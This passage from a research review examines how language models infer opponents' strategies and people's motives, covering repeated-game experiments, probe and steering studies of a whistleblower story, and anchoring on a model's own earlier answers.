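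Sobotka and colleagues then made the type harder to infer. In a second condition, each type has one strategy for rounds labelled blue and another for rounds labelled red. In a third, the prompt gives only each type's payoffs, so the model has to work out how a player with those payoffs would behave and compare this with the record. Guessing would be right half the time. The last column of the table, calculated from the sample prompts, shows how much an average move adds to the log-odds of type 2 when type 2 is playing.

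| What distinguishes the two types | Accuracy of the models' beliefs | Evidence per move |
|---|---|---|
| One strategy each | Above 75% for the larger models | 0.26 |
| One strategy each for blue rounds and one for red | Below 65% | 0.82 |
| Payoffs | The same or lower, sometimes close to 50% | 0.08 |

The drop between the first two conditions looks like a real failure of inference, since a move in the second sample prompt provides about three times as much evidence as one in the first. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering, did better in the second condition than in the first. The third result is harder to interpret because its sample prompt provides much weaker evidence, so an ideal observer would make more mistakes too. The prompt also omits that the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy, a choice rule the model needs to predict moves from payoffs.

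In round 15 of games played by Llama 3.1 70B, a probe learned to recover the opponent's first and latest moves from the model's activations after about 20 passes through its training data, and needed the most passes for those in the middle. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and the end and defecting in between. That would work only if the model also gave the middle moves less weight when choosing its own move, which the probe's results do not show.

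### Updates that become too small

The researchers measured updating with Imran and colleagues' Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which is the correlation between observed and expected changes in log-odds, and with the slope of the fitted line. For Llama 3.1 70B's decoded beliefs about the opponent's type, the slope began near 1, so the early revisions were about the right size. The slope fell below 1 as the game went on, meaning the model still revised in the right direction but by too little. The correlation also fell, to less than half its initial value by round 10, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely from the start and also got worse.

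These slopes are better evidence of conservatism than the low ones that Imran and colleagues reported. Noise in the model's own likelihoods could have flattened theirs, but here the expected changes follow exactly from the probabilities in the prompt, and random error in the beliefs alone would not lower the slope. (In poker and The Chameleon, the likelihoods again come from a model.)

One possible cause is that the model relies on the proportion of A moves and neglects the total number of moves. With the two types above, three As in five moves make type 2 75% likely, while twelve As in twenty make it 99% likely. An observer who relied on the proportion would give the same answer both times, and each new move would change that answer less than the one before. Sobotka and colleagues did not test this explanation. The result fits Guiomar and colleagues' finding that weak models gave each later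 piece of evidence less weight.

The stated beliefs of three newer models, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed the same decline, although it was slower in the two that reasoned first. The decline also persisted when the researchers rewrote the game as a series of meetings between the heads of two companies.

Written reasoning can introduce new errors. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, over 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after every sentence and asked which of five opponents it was facing and what it would do. The table compares its answers before any reasoning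 with those at the end.

| Opponent | Identified, before | Identified, after | Probability of the best move, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Chooses at random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Cooperates until the model defects, then always defects | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat (copies the model's last move) | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

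Reasoning improved play against every opponent except tit-for-tat. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended up misidentifying its opponent, it had given the right answer earlier in the same round. In one of these rounds, it settled on tit-for-tat, then abandoned the idea after reviewing one of its own old defections. As the games went on, the model expressed less doubt in its reasoning, whether its belief was right or wrong, and it rarely reconsidered a wrong belief once it had settled on one.

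Some of these mistakes were unavoidable given the model's input, which covered only the last ten rounds. If both players defected in all ten, tit-for-tat and an opponent who always defects would have made the same moves, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a Bayesian observer would learn nothing about which one it faced. But the model's own defections had produced that record, and cooperating once would have revealed which opponent it had.

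### From belief to move

A model that has a good belief may still play badly. In the first game, Sobotka and colleagues worked out which move would have been best if the decoded belief were right. That move would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, acting on the decoded belief would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over random play, but the model's own play achieved only 34.4%. The researchers call this the belief-action gap and also found it with stated beliefs.

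Part of the explanation is a simple bias toward the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the better move, but gave B a much lower probability when B was better, regardless of which letter came first in the prompt. The decoded belief also had a limited influence on play. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different opponent, play in the first game moved in the intended direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' moves considerably but did not consistently raise their scores.

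The gap is narrower in GPT-5.4 mini. Playing the best reply to its own stated belief would have raised its expected score in only 8.5% of games when it had two actions to choose from, and in 28.1% when it had three.

Good play is equally poor evidence of an accurate belief about the opponent. In one of the sample prompts, B earns the model 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so a player who always chooses B does as well as possible without any view of the opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that the model recognised the random opponent only 26% of the time but made the best move with a probability of 87%, because it tended to defect when unsure and defection is the best reply to random play. In the condition where types differed in their payoffs, Llama 3.1 70B chose the best reply 94% of the time, although the opponent's type was harder to decode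 there than in the other two conditions.

### Hide-and-seek

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) study this problem in *Beyond Successful Play* using a game of hide-and-seek. In each round, both players choose one of two options. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses a point if they differ, and the hider's points are the reverse. The language model plays against programs that keep explicit beliefs about what it will do and update them after every round. The simplest program learns how often the model picks each option, and more advanced ones assume that the model is also learning about them. In every round, the simulator records the opponent's belief that the model will choose option 1 and the opponent's own probability of choosing it.

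A player's choice in this game depends only on whether their forecast is above or below 50%. If the opponent has a 90% chance of choosing option 1, a seeker who forecasts 51% and one who forecasts 90% both choose option 1 and earn the same. A model's score can therefore improve while its forecasts remain poor. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on good moves, it scored better in both roles against an advanced opponent, but its reports of what opponents believed were still less accurate than answering 50% every time.

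Researchers tested GPT-5.4 on recorded matches, where its answers could not change the evidence, to find out where the difficulty lies. When given the opponent's exact update rules, it calculated the opponent's next-move probability to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. Without the rules, it had to infer the opponent's belief from the moves, and its estimates typically missed by 16 percentage points, while a constant answer of 50% would have missed by 11. The histories contained more information than GPT-5.4's estimates reflected. A predictor trained on other matches made forecasts from the same moves with about a third of the squared error, although it had the advantage of practice on these opponents.

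Then the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's true belief in place of its own estimate. It chose the best move in 96.3% of decisions, up from 66.7%, and the squared error of its forecasts fell from 0.043 to 0.015. Beliefs taken from other matches led to worse choices than the true ones, so the improvement depended on the content of the belief.

GPT-5.4 could use a correct belief about its opponent but could not reliably infer one. Using one is easier, since a hider who expects the seeker to pick option 1 will pick option 2. Inferring one is harder here than in the two-type game because the opponent's belief changes every round. The result also comes from a small sample of 54 decisions in six matches of a single game.

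### Proofs that assume Bayesian players

Economists have long studied whether players who learn about each other end up in equilibrium. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends that work to language agents. Its main theorem shows that play in an infinitely repeated game eventually comes close to an equilibrium if every agent updates its beliefs about the others by Bayes' rule and eventually plays close to the best reply to those beliefs.

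Language models choose their words partly at random, so Kang allows an agent to draw one hypothesis about its opponent from the posterior and play the best reply to it. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the most this can cost is the probability that two such draws would differ:

maximum loss = 1 − sum of (probability of each hypothesis)²

The maximum loss is 0.43 at 69% and 31%, and 0.02 at 99% and 1%. The proof for such agents therefore requires the posterior to converge on the truth. Kang assumes that the agent considers a finite list of strategies that includes the true one, and that the probability of the true strategy, or of others that call for the same replies, approaches 1.

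The experiments cast doubt on the first condition, Bayesian updating. Kang supports this condition with the theory of in-context learning and cites, among others, Falck and colleagues, who actually concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Shrinking updates also threaten the assumption that the posterior settles on the truth, to a degree that depends on how fast they shrink. For the two types with probabilities of 0.28 and 0.63, an observer who starts at even odds and faces type 2 needs about 17 moves, on average, to become 99% sure of the type.

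| Weight given to the nth move | Moves needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|
| Full weight | About 17 |
| 1/√n of full weight | About 90 |
| 1/n of full weight | About 20 million |
| 1/n² of full weight | Never (levels off at about 61%) |

Sobotka and colleagues report that the slope falls but give no rate that would place their models in one of these rows. Their prompts listed the true type, so the experiments do not test the assumption that the agent has considered the truth. The gap between the models' beliefs and actions counts against the second condition, that play comes close to the best reply. The theorem excludes games of pure opposition such as hide-and-seek, but hide-and-seek tests the same ability to update.

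In simulations of five other games with Qwen 3.5-27B, Kang found the behaviour that the theory predicts, but the set-up avoided both weaknesses. A search procedure chose the best reply, and the listed strategies were deterministic, so a single unexpected move was enough to eliminate a wrong one, which does not require updates of the right size. Type 1 and type 2 cannot be separated this way because either may play A or B at any time, so an observer has to add up many small pieces of evidence. Judging Ruth's motives also requires adding up such evidence, since a kind organiser sometimes takes the good shift too.

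### Strategies and motives

A strategy type describes what a player does but not why. An opponent who plays A 63% of the time may want points, may want to deny them to the model, or may have no aim. To infer a motive, an observer also needs to know what each move is worth to the player and how reliably the player acts on that value. The models' beliefs were least accurate in the condition where the types had different payoffs, which came closest to testing inference about motives.

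These games also provide little evidence about priors learned from text. The prompts in the two-type game call the opponent "Player 1" and use randomly drawn probabilities, and nothing in a model's training would lead it to expect 0.63 rather than 0.28. The shrinking updates therefore reflect how models weight evidence. A model that barely reacts to Ruth's fifteenth rota need not be sticking to a first impression of her, because models can become slow to revise even when they started with no opinion.

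The Prisoner's Dilemma is less neutral because so much has been written about it. Before any reasoning, Tirapongprasert and colleagues' model identified constant defectors and, about half the time, tit-for-tat, but almost never recognised unconditional cooperators or random players. This would fit a prior favouring the first two strategies, although the model had already been given the recent moves. In one round against tit-for-tat, the model first considered the right answer but then attributed motives to a program that copied its last move, concluding that the opponent was trying to punish and exploit it.

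## Motives that models attribute to people described in text

Tests with coins, flights and card games measure how a model weighs evidence, but two studies from late 2026 asked models directly about a person's motives, as a user asking about Ruth would. The models read a short story about a doctor who discovers a colleague's fraud, and then rated the doctor's motives. Nobody can compute the right answer, because the story does not give the rates at which dutiful and malicious doctors report fraud. The researchers therefore compared the models with people, and in one study they also compared a model's answers with its internal activations.

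### The whistleblowing physician

The story comes from experiments by Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues. Dr Schmitt, a hospital physician, bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place, and a colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. In the story's four versions, Dr Bauer either keeps quiet or tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Readers then rate, from 1 to 6, how far they agree with twelve statements about what Dr Bauer wanted, three each on duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm. They also rate his character on sixteen traits.

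Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave the story to five models. Each model answered each version as 200 simulated respondents, similar in age, gender and student status to a human sample. Brotzeller and colleagues had already collected ratings from 125 people who read about the fraud as a recent event in their own team, and from 742 others who read that they had heard about it some time later.

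People and models largely agreed about Dr Bauer's character but disagreed about why he acted. Across the four versions, each model's average character ratings correlated at 0.90 or more with those of the smaller human sample. The table, which uses the same human sample, shows how much the average rating of each motive changed between the version in which he stayed silent and the one in which he reported the fraud.

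| | Duty | Concern for others | Self-interest | Intent to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +2.55 | −0.01 | −0.80 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.74 | +1.74 | −1.06 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +3.62 | +2.60 | −0.73 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.95 | +2.15 | −2.76 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | −0.31 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +3.93 | +3.52 | −3.07 | −0.38 |

People thought that the doctor who reported the fraud acted much more from duty than the one who kept quiet, but no more out of concern for others. Every model's rating of concern for others was higher for the doctor who reported it, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also suspected him of more intent to harm, while the models' ratings of that motive differed by less than half a point between the two doctors.

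Almost all of the extra suspicion came from the newspaper version. People's average rating of intent to harm was 1.98 when Dr Bauer went to the compliance department and 3.68 when he went to the press. Of the study's comparisons, this one comes closest to testing updating, because the two versions differ only in where Dr Bauer reports the fraud. The models' ratings rose less, from 1.31 to 2.63 for Llama, from 1.23 to 2.18 for Gemini, and by under half a point for the other three. People's ratings of duty fell by 1.54 points between the same two versions, while Llama's fell by 0.90 and the other models' by no more than 0.24.

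Some of this stability comes from the limits of the rating scale. Gemini rated every duty statement 6 for every simulated respondent when Dr Bauer went to the compliance department or the authorities. Depending on the model, 45% to 71% of all responses had a 6 on all three duty statements. If a model's estimate of duty is higher than a 6 can express, the estimate can fall somewhat before the rating changes.

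The models' ratings of intent to harm were also more weakly related to their ratings of Dr Bauer's character. With the other motives held constant, people rated his character 0.13 to 0.15 points lower for each additional point of intent to harm. For the models, the change ranged from 0.07 points lower to 0.01 points higher, though their ratings covered a narrow range, which can distort this kind of estimate.

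### A kind prior or a strong reading of one act

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found a similar pattern in newer models, including four from Anthropic: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Compared with people, all four rated the doctor who reported the fraud as more concerned for others (by 0.59 to 1.59 points), less self-interested (by 0.10 to 1.46) and less intent on harm (by 0.08 to 1.71). Their ratings of duty as a motive were within 0.4 points of people's, except when he went to the newspaper, where they were 0.47 to 1.21 points higher. Opus reasoned at its low-effort setting and the others answered immediately, so longer reasoning might change these figures.

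Wu and Shi call the pattern charity by default and suggest that models start with a different prior, one that idealises people's motives. The ratings of the silent doctor complicate this explanation, because a reader with a generally high opinion of doctors ought to think better of the silent one too. Gemma 4 12B, the open model that Wu and Shi studied most closely, rated him lower than people did on every motive, including duty and concern for others. In Wu and Dreher's data, Gemini rated his sense of duty at 1.01 and his self-interest at 4.78, while people rated them at 2.37 and 3.80.

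Different likelihoods would explain this more easily. Suppose two readers both start at even odds that Dr Bauer cares about duty rather than his own interests. One believes that 70% of dutiful doctors and 40% of self-interested ones would report a colleague, and the other believes that 90% and 10% would. If he reports the fraud, the probability that he is dutiful rises to 64% for the first reader and 90% for the second. If he keeps quiet, it falls to 33% and 10%. The second reader seems charitable if he reports and harsh if he doesn't, though both readers started with the same opinion of him. Liu and colleagues found that models expect people to act more rationally than they do, which also fits this explanation. Gemini and gpt-oss-120b, at least, seem to treat the act as stronger evidence of motive than people do.

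Intent to harm is different, because the models rated it low whatever Dr Bauer did. When he kept quiet, people rated it 2.06 and the five models rated it between 1.06 and 1.84. A low prior fits this well, and could also explain why the models' ratings rose so little when he went to the newspaper. If someone who wants to harm a colleague is seven times as likely to go to the press as someone who doesn't, a reader who began with a 30% suspicion of malice should move to 75%, and one who began with 2% should move to 12.5%.

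The ratings cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody rated Dr Bauer before he acted. They also measure degrees of agreement, not probabilities, so a reader could give all four motives a 6. The human average is a comparison rather than a correct answer, because people may be too suspicious of whistleblowers, just as they may read too much into an assigned essay.

### Decoded and stated motives

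When a model gives a low rating for a person's intent to harm, it may not have inferred any such intent, or it may have inferred it and left it out of the answer. Companies train their assistants to be considerate, which might discourage a model from accusing a whistleblower of malice. A test of updating could therefore miss even a complete revision of the model's view if the model keeps giving the same polite answer.

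To distinguish these possibilities, Wu and Shi trained linear probes on Gemma's activations, one for each motive. The training texts described 70 everyday events, each in four versions. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the neighbour upstairs keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. Depending on the version, he believes in keeping to the rules, worries about the dog, hopes to get the neighbour's larger flat, or wants to get the neighbour into trouble after an argument. The rest of the text stays the same, so the probes cannot identify the motive from the act.

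Wu and Shi then took two measurements just before Gemma answered each question about Dr Bauer. One was the probe's reading, and the other was the average rating implied by the probabilities that the model gave to the digits 1 to 6. They put both on a common scale:

index = (reading − average for texts stating the opposite motive) ÷ (average for texts stating the motive − average for texts stating the opposite)

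An index of 1 matches texts that state the motive outright, and 0 matches texts that state its opposite. Wu and Shi treated duty as the opposite of intent to harm, and concern for others as the opposite of self-interest. They preregistered the competing predictions and tested them on 200 new simulated respondents per version.

| Motive | Compliance department: decoded | Compliance department: stated | Authorities: decoded | Authorities: stated |
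|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The stated and decoded values are both close to zero for self-interest and intent to harm. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma reports little malice because it represents little. The stated values for duty and concern for others are far above the decoded ones. The stated value for duty exceeds 1, which means that Gemma attributes more duty to Dr Bauer, whose motives the story never mentions, than to characters whose sense of duty the text explicitly describes.

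The excess also affects how far the model appears to revise its view. Between the compliance department and the newspaper, decoded duty fell from 0.69 to 0.42, while stated duty fell only half as far, from 1.18 to 1.05. Decoded concern for others rose from 0.05 to 0.27, while stated concern fell from 0.79 to 0.50. A researcher with only the ratings would find Gemma slow to lower its opinion of Dr Bauer's sense of duty, but much of that slowness would come from the way the model answers.

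The result about malice is less secure than the one about virtue. Stated intent to harm was 0.12 and 0.15 below the decoded value in the two versions that Wu and Shi had chosen for the test. The 95% intervals for both gaps include zero, but the estimates lie at the very edge of the intervals. When the researchers refitted the probe on resampled sets of texts, they nearly always got a smaller gap or one in the opposite direction. Some suppression is still possible.

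The probe can detect malice in Dr Bauer's story. When Wu and Shi added that he wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, decoded intent to harm rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. The probe for self-interest did less well when the motive was only implied. Adding that the two doctors were rivals for the same position raised the stated rating of self-interest by 0.50 but the decoded value by only 0.03. The probe apparently missed something that the rating reflected, so a low reading from this probe in the original story is weak evidence that Gemma detected no self-interest there.

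It also remains unclear whether pretraining text or later training made the model charitable. Wu and Shi tested the pretrained version of Gemma, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Its ratings barely differed even between texts that stated opposite motives, so the comparison could not answer the question.

### A grudge, in ratings and in free text

A questionnaire suggests motives that a reader might never have thought of. In another of Brotzeller's experiments, 201 people explained in their own words why Stephan, an insurance employee, had reported his colleagues' misleading advice to customers or kept quiet about it. Wu and Shi had Gemma complete a sentence about what Stephan wanted, 100 times for each version of the story. They repeated this with an added sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against the colleagues, and again with one of similar length about moving an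 armchair in his flat. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was not shown the source of each answer, sorted all the answers by motive. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned wanting to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues.

| | Kept quiet | Told the company | Told the regulator | Told a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.5% | 11.8% | 9.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemma | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
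| Gemma, with the armchair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma, with the grudge | 69% | 61% | 55% | 93% |

In the hospital story, a sentence giving Dr Bauer a reason to resent Dr Schmitt had a much smaller effect. It raised decoded intent to harm by 0.24 and stated intent to harm by 0.20, or about half a point on the six-point scale. Although Gemma's ratings changed little, its free-text answers went from never suggesting malice to suggesting it most of the time.

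Both can be true of a single change in belief. A completion has to name something, and it usually names only one or two motives. An explanation that the model considers a plausible second choice may hardly ever appear, and may then turn up in most completions once it becomes the first choice. For two competing explanations, a simple rule describes this:

odds of naming a motive = (odds that the motive is the true one)^k

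At k = 1, the model names each motive at a rate equal to the probability it assigns to that motive. As k increases, it names the more probable motive more often, much as a larger β makes people choose the better option more reliably. For example, a grudge with a likelihood ratio of 3.5 would raise the probability of a hostile motive from 30% to 60%. If k were 5, the share of completions naming that motive would rise from 1% to 88%. Nobody has measured k for Gemma, but a moderate revision in probability could produce figures like those in the table.

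Ratings may understate how much a model revises its view of a person's motive. In a preliminary check with one simulated respondent, Gemma's rating of intent to harm was only 2.06 out of 6 when the story stated outright that Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague, and 1.01 when it stated that he wanted to protect the patients. A reader who believed the story would be certain of the motive in both cases.

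The two measures also cover different motives. The free-text coding counts "get back at them" as hostile, while the questionnaire covers harming others, humiliating them and making them look bad, but not revenge. Also, a writer who mentions a grudge in so short a story probably means it to explain what happens next. A good predictor of text would therefore make the grudge the motive, even if most real employees with a grudge report fraud for other reasons. The sentence about an armchair shows that not just any extra sentence has this effect, but it doesn't test this explanation, because no reader would take an armchair for a clue to a motive.

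For these reasons, a share of completions is not a credence, the probability that a judge would give to a claim. If the newspaper version's 1% and 93% were credences, the grudge would have a likelihood ratio of about 1,300. Replacing the 1% with the armchair version's 7% lowers the ratio to about 180. When Stephan told the company, the armchair also raised the share of completions that mentioned duty from 35% to 72% and lowered the share that mentioned self-interest from 44% to 6%. If these shares were credences, such large changes in response to an armchair would be hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule.

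No human participants read the versions with a grudge, so there is no human baseline for how much the grudge should affect judgments of motive. The experiment shows that Gemma can readily attribute malice when the text gives it a reason to. This is evidence that its prior for malice is not zero and that training has not simply prevented it from mentioning bad motives.

### Steering the motive

If Gemma's ratings depend on how it represents Dr Bauer's motives, changing the representation should change the ratings. Wu and Shi took the difference between the average activations for texts stating a motive and for texts stating its opposite. They multiplied this difference by a strength α and added it to Gemma's activations at the point of answering, so α = 1 shifts the activations by the full difference.

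Without steering, Gemma's ratings were on average 0.70 points below people's for intent to harm and 0.89 below for self-interest. A steering strength of 0.88 in the direction of intent to harm raised that rating to the human level, and 0.92 did the same for self-interest. The rating for concern for others started 0.53 points too high and reached the human level at a strength of only 0.27 in the direction of its opposite. The rating for duty started 0.37 points too high and barely changed until the strength passed 0.8. It then fell steeply and crossed the human level at about 0.90, but at that strength the rating for concern for others was 0.81 points too low.

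Steering changed ratings of several motives at once. Steering towards intent to harm also raised ratings of self-interest almost to the human level, and ratings of concern for others, which were already too high, by another 0.25 points. No single steering intervention reproduced the whole human profile. The steering directions seem to encode a broad distinction between good and bad motives, along with something harder to describe.

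An earlier round of the experiment weakens the evidence linking the probes to the answers. When Wu and Shi moved the activations along the intent-to-harm probe's own direction, shifts of up to five times the distance between the two kinds of text changed the rating by at most 0.07 on the common scale. Much larger shifts stopped the model from answering with a digit. The probe's direction is useful for reading the motive but evidently has little influence on the rating, whereas the difference between the averages does influence it. A decoded motive is a useful estimate of what the model represents, but the model may base its answer on other information.

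In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments with personas, steering shifted the log-odds as a different prior would. Wu and Shi's steering could work similarly, but they did not combine it with new evidence. A direct test of the charitable prior would be to steer the model towards suspicion, add evidence about Dr Bauer, and measure whether the evidence still shifts the log-odds by the same amount.

### Doctors, nurses and the motives of Person X

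The whistleblower studies did not measure the models' judgments before presenting the evidence. Vitali and Banaji did so in their test with the doctor and the nurse, using the same questions that Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji had asked people in a 2019 experiment. Before the evidence, GPT-4o typically gave the man a 73% chance of being the doctor and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 67%, close to the human figure of about 70%.

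The models' revised answers are a poor test of updating because the models almost always estimated that no nurse performs surgery. Only 35% of people gave that estimate, so the human data are a better test. When the woman had performed the surgery, people put the probability that she was the doctor at 78% on average, and their own priors and likelihoods implied 72%. When the man had performed it, they put the probability that he was the doctor at 86%, and their priors and likelihoods implied 88%.

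Rounding could explain why GPT-4o's answers fell short of 100%. The model typically put the chance that the woman was the doctor at 27%, then raised it to 95% after learning that she had performed surgery, a likelihood ratio of about 51. If 33% of female doctors perform surgery, as the model estimated on average, that ratio implies that about 0.6% of nurses do, which a model answering in whole percentages could reasonably round to zero or one. The shortfall is therefore poor evidence that a stereotype about doctors kept GPT-4o from updating fully. The order of the questions also affected people's answers, though less than it affected either model's.

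The other half of the study is more closely related to motives. Vitali and Banaji told the models that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that Person X thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this opinion from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. People's median ratings were 3 or 4. GPT-4o's median was 2 on every scale and Claude's was 1, and Claude rated the opinion's fairness 1 every time. In a version where the models shared out imaginary money, Claude gave Person X nothing, but gave 15 cents to someone who thought the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors.

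Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, since the models had just relied on similar statistics about men and women in a question about pilots and flight attendants. The charge is doubtful given the models' own numbers. If no nurse ever performs surgery, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors and Person X is wrong, which would justify a low mark for accuracy. A 1 for fairness is harder to explain unless the model also assumed something about why Person X holds the opinion. Cao and colleagues had pointed out that people judging Person X may infer that the opinion comes from prejudice and not from statistics. If the models made this inference, they drew a hostile conclusion about someone's motives from a single remark, so any charity they show whistleblowers does not extend to everyone.

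Each of these experiments gives the model very little evidence about the person. Dr Bauer makes one choice, the grudge takes up one sentence, and Person X expresses one opinion. None of them puts a model in the position of Ruth's observer, who has already formed a view of someone's motives and then sees a series of choices that count against it. The results show how models interpret an isolated act, but not whether they would keep a charitable interpretation after a second or a fifth act that counted against it.

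### Character or circumstances

Someone's actions can be explained by their motives or by their circumstances, and several benchmarks test which kind of explanation models prefer. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, asked three open models to explain why a named person had succeeded or failed at a task such as an exam. The models chose between effort, ability, the difficulty of the task and luck. The smallest, Aya Expanse 8B, favoured difficulty and luck, while Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B favoured effort and ability. The preferences also varied with the gender, nationality, race and religion that the person's name suggested. These are causes of an outcome rather than reasons for acting, but the results show that models do not all err in the same direction.

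A model's explanation of behavior can also depend on the model's role. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), tested 20 models for 30 biases, including the fundamental attribution error, and found every bias in at least some of the models. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) describes a discrepancy in how AI agents explain failures that resembles the human habit of blaming circumstances for one's own failures and character for other people's.

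Some errors occur because the model does not consider the person's aim. In *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*, Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026) had models classify social media posts written during disasters. One post addressed anyone whose horses needed shelter from a wildfire and included a link. Llama 3, reasoning step by step, classified it as a request for help. When prompted to first write down what the user was trying to achieve, it correctly classified the post as an offer. The model could infer the goal but did not use it without that prompt, much as Gemma 2 9B did not use its own ratings of travellers' preferences.

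Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, tested how models use such information when they assign blame. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The platoon leader picks the one where he knows people are working, and a soldier who also knows this carries out the order. The models rated each person's responsibility and blame on a four-level scale. The best of 32 models, Grok-4.3, exactly matched the human experts' ratings 58% of the time, even though the researchers had kept only questions on which both experts agreed.

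Yu and colleagues also trained linear probes on five smaller models. In the better models, the probes were right almost 90% of the time about whether a character had acted deliberately and whether he had a duty to prevent the harm. Steering the models along the directions for these two factors changed their judgments as psychological theory predicts. The results were less consistent for whether the character had acted freely or under pressure, and for whether he could have prevented the outcome. A model with that weakness might blame Ruth for the good shifts even if the clinic's manager had dictated her rotas.

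## Anchoring, overconfidence and the order of evidence

A model may be justified in barely revising its view of Ruth's motives if, for example, it has already read several years of her rotas. Researchers can check whether a strong prior accounts for the small revision by recording the probability the model assigns to a motive before it sees the new evidence.

A number that carries no information can cause the same small revision, an effect called anchoring. For example, if the user mentions that the clinic fills 95% of its shifts on time, the model's estimate of Ruth's kindness may move towards 95%. To isolate anchoring, an experimenter chooses the number at random, or replaces it with a meaningless string of letters, and checks whether the estimate changes.

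A model may also stick to an opinion because it has already stated it. Its earlier replies stay in the prompt, so its first opinion of Ruth is part of the input for every later answer. To test this, an experimenter can delete that reply, or attribute it to someone else, without changing the evidence about Ruth.

Researchers have applied these controls mostly to questions of fact, such as the latitude of a city, and hardly ever to motives. The same controls would work for a question about Ruth's motives, but the effects could be larger or smaller.

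### The model's first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, rescaled to match its actual accuracy. A second prompt repeated the question and added advice said to come from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers made up this advice, so they could control whether it agreed with Gemma, disagreed or gave no answer. Some prompts included Gemma's first answer, and others replaced it with "xx". Because Gemma keeps no memory between prompts, this removed the answer completely, which is impossible with a human participant.

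Gemma changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed an answer it could see.

Because the prompt states the adviser's accuracy, Bayes' rule gives an exact posterior. Suppose Gemma is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds on Gemma's answer should fall from 4:1 to about 1.7:1, or 63%. The table shows how many percentage points Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian figure, on average.

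| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

Seeing its own earlier answer made Gemma 21 points too confident, although the answer added no new information. Psychologists call this a choice-supportive bias. When the answer was hidden, contrary advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule requires, and supporting advice 1.10 times as much. When the answer was visible and the advice was contrary, the overconfidence and the overreaction to advice partly cancelled, so Gemma's confidence was only 9 points too high. An experimenter who tested only ordinary conversations, where earlier answers stay visible, could miss both errors.

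Gemma gave disagreement more weight than a Bayesian observer would. Such an observer should switch answers only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With its answer hidden, Gemma switched half the time when it had been 96% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagreed. If Gemma then assigned the two options equal probability, it had treated the advice as having a likelihood ratio of 24, when the correct ratio was 2.3. An adviser with 50% accuracy provides no information, yet Gemma switched half the time when such an adviser disagreed and its own confidence had been 77%.

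Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations for the effect of the visible answer. In a simple task about even numbers, Gemma changed 74.5% of the wrong answers that the researchers substituted for its own, compared with 8.8% of its own answers, which suggests it was not merely copying. To test whether text in the prompt was outweighing knowledge from training, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that Gemma needed no outside knowledge. It still changed visible answers about half as often as hidden ones.

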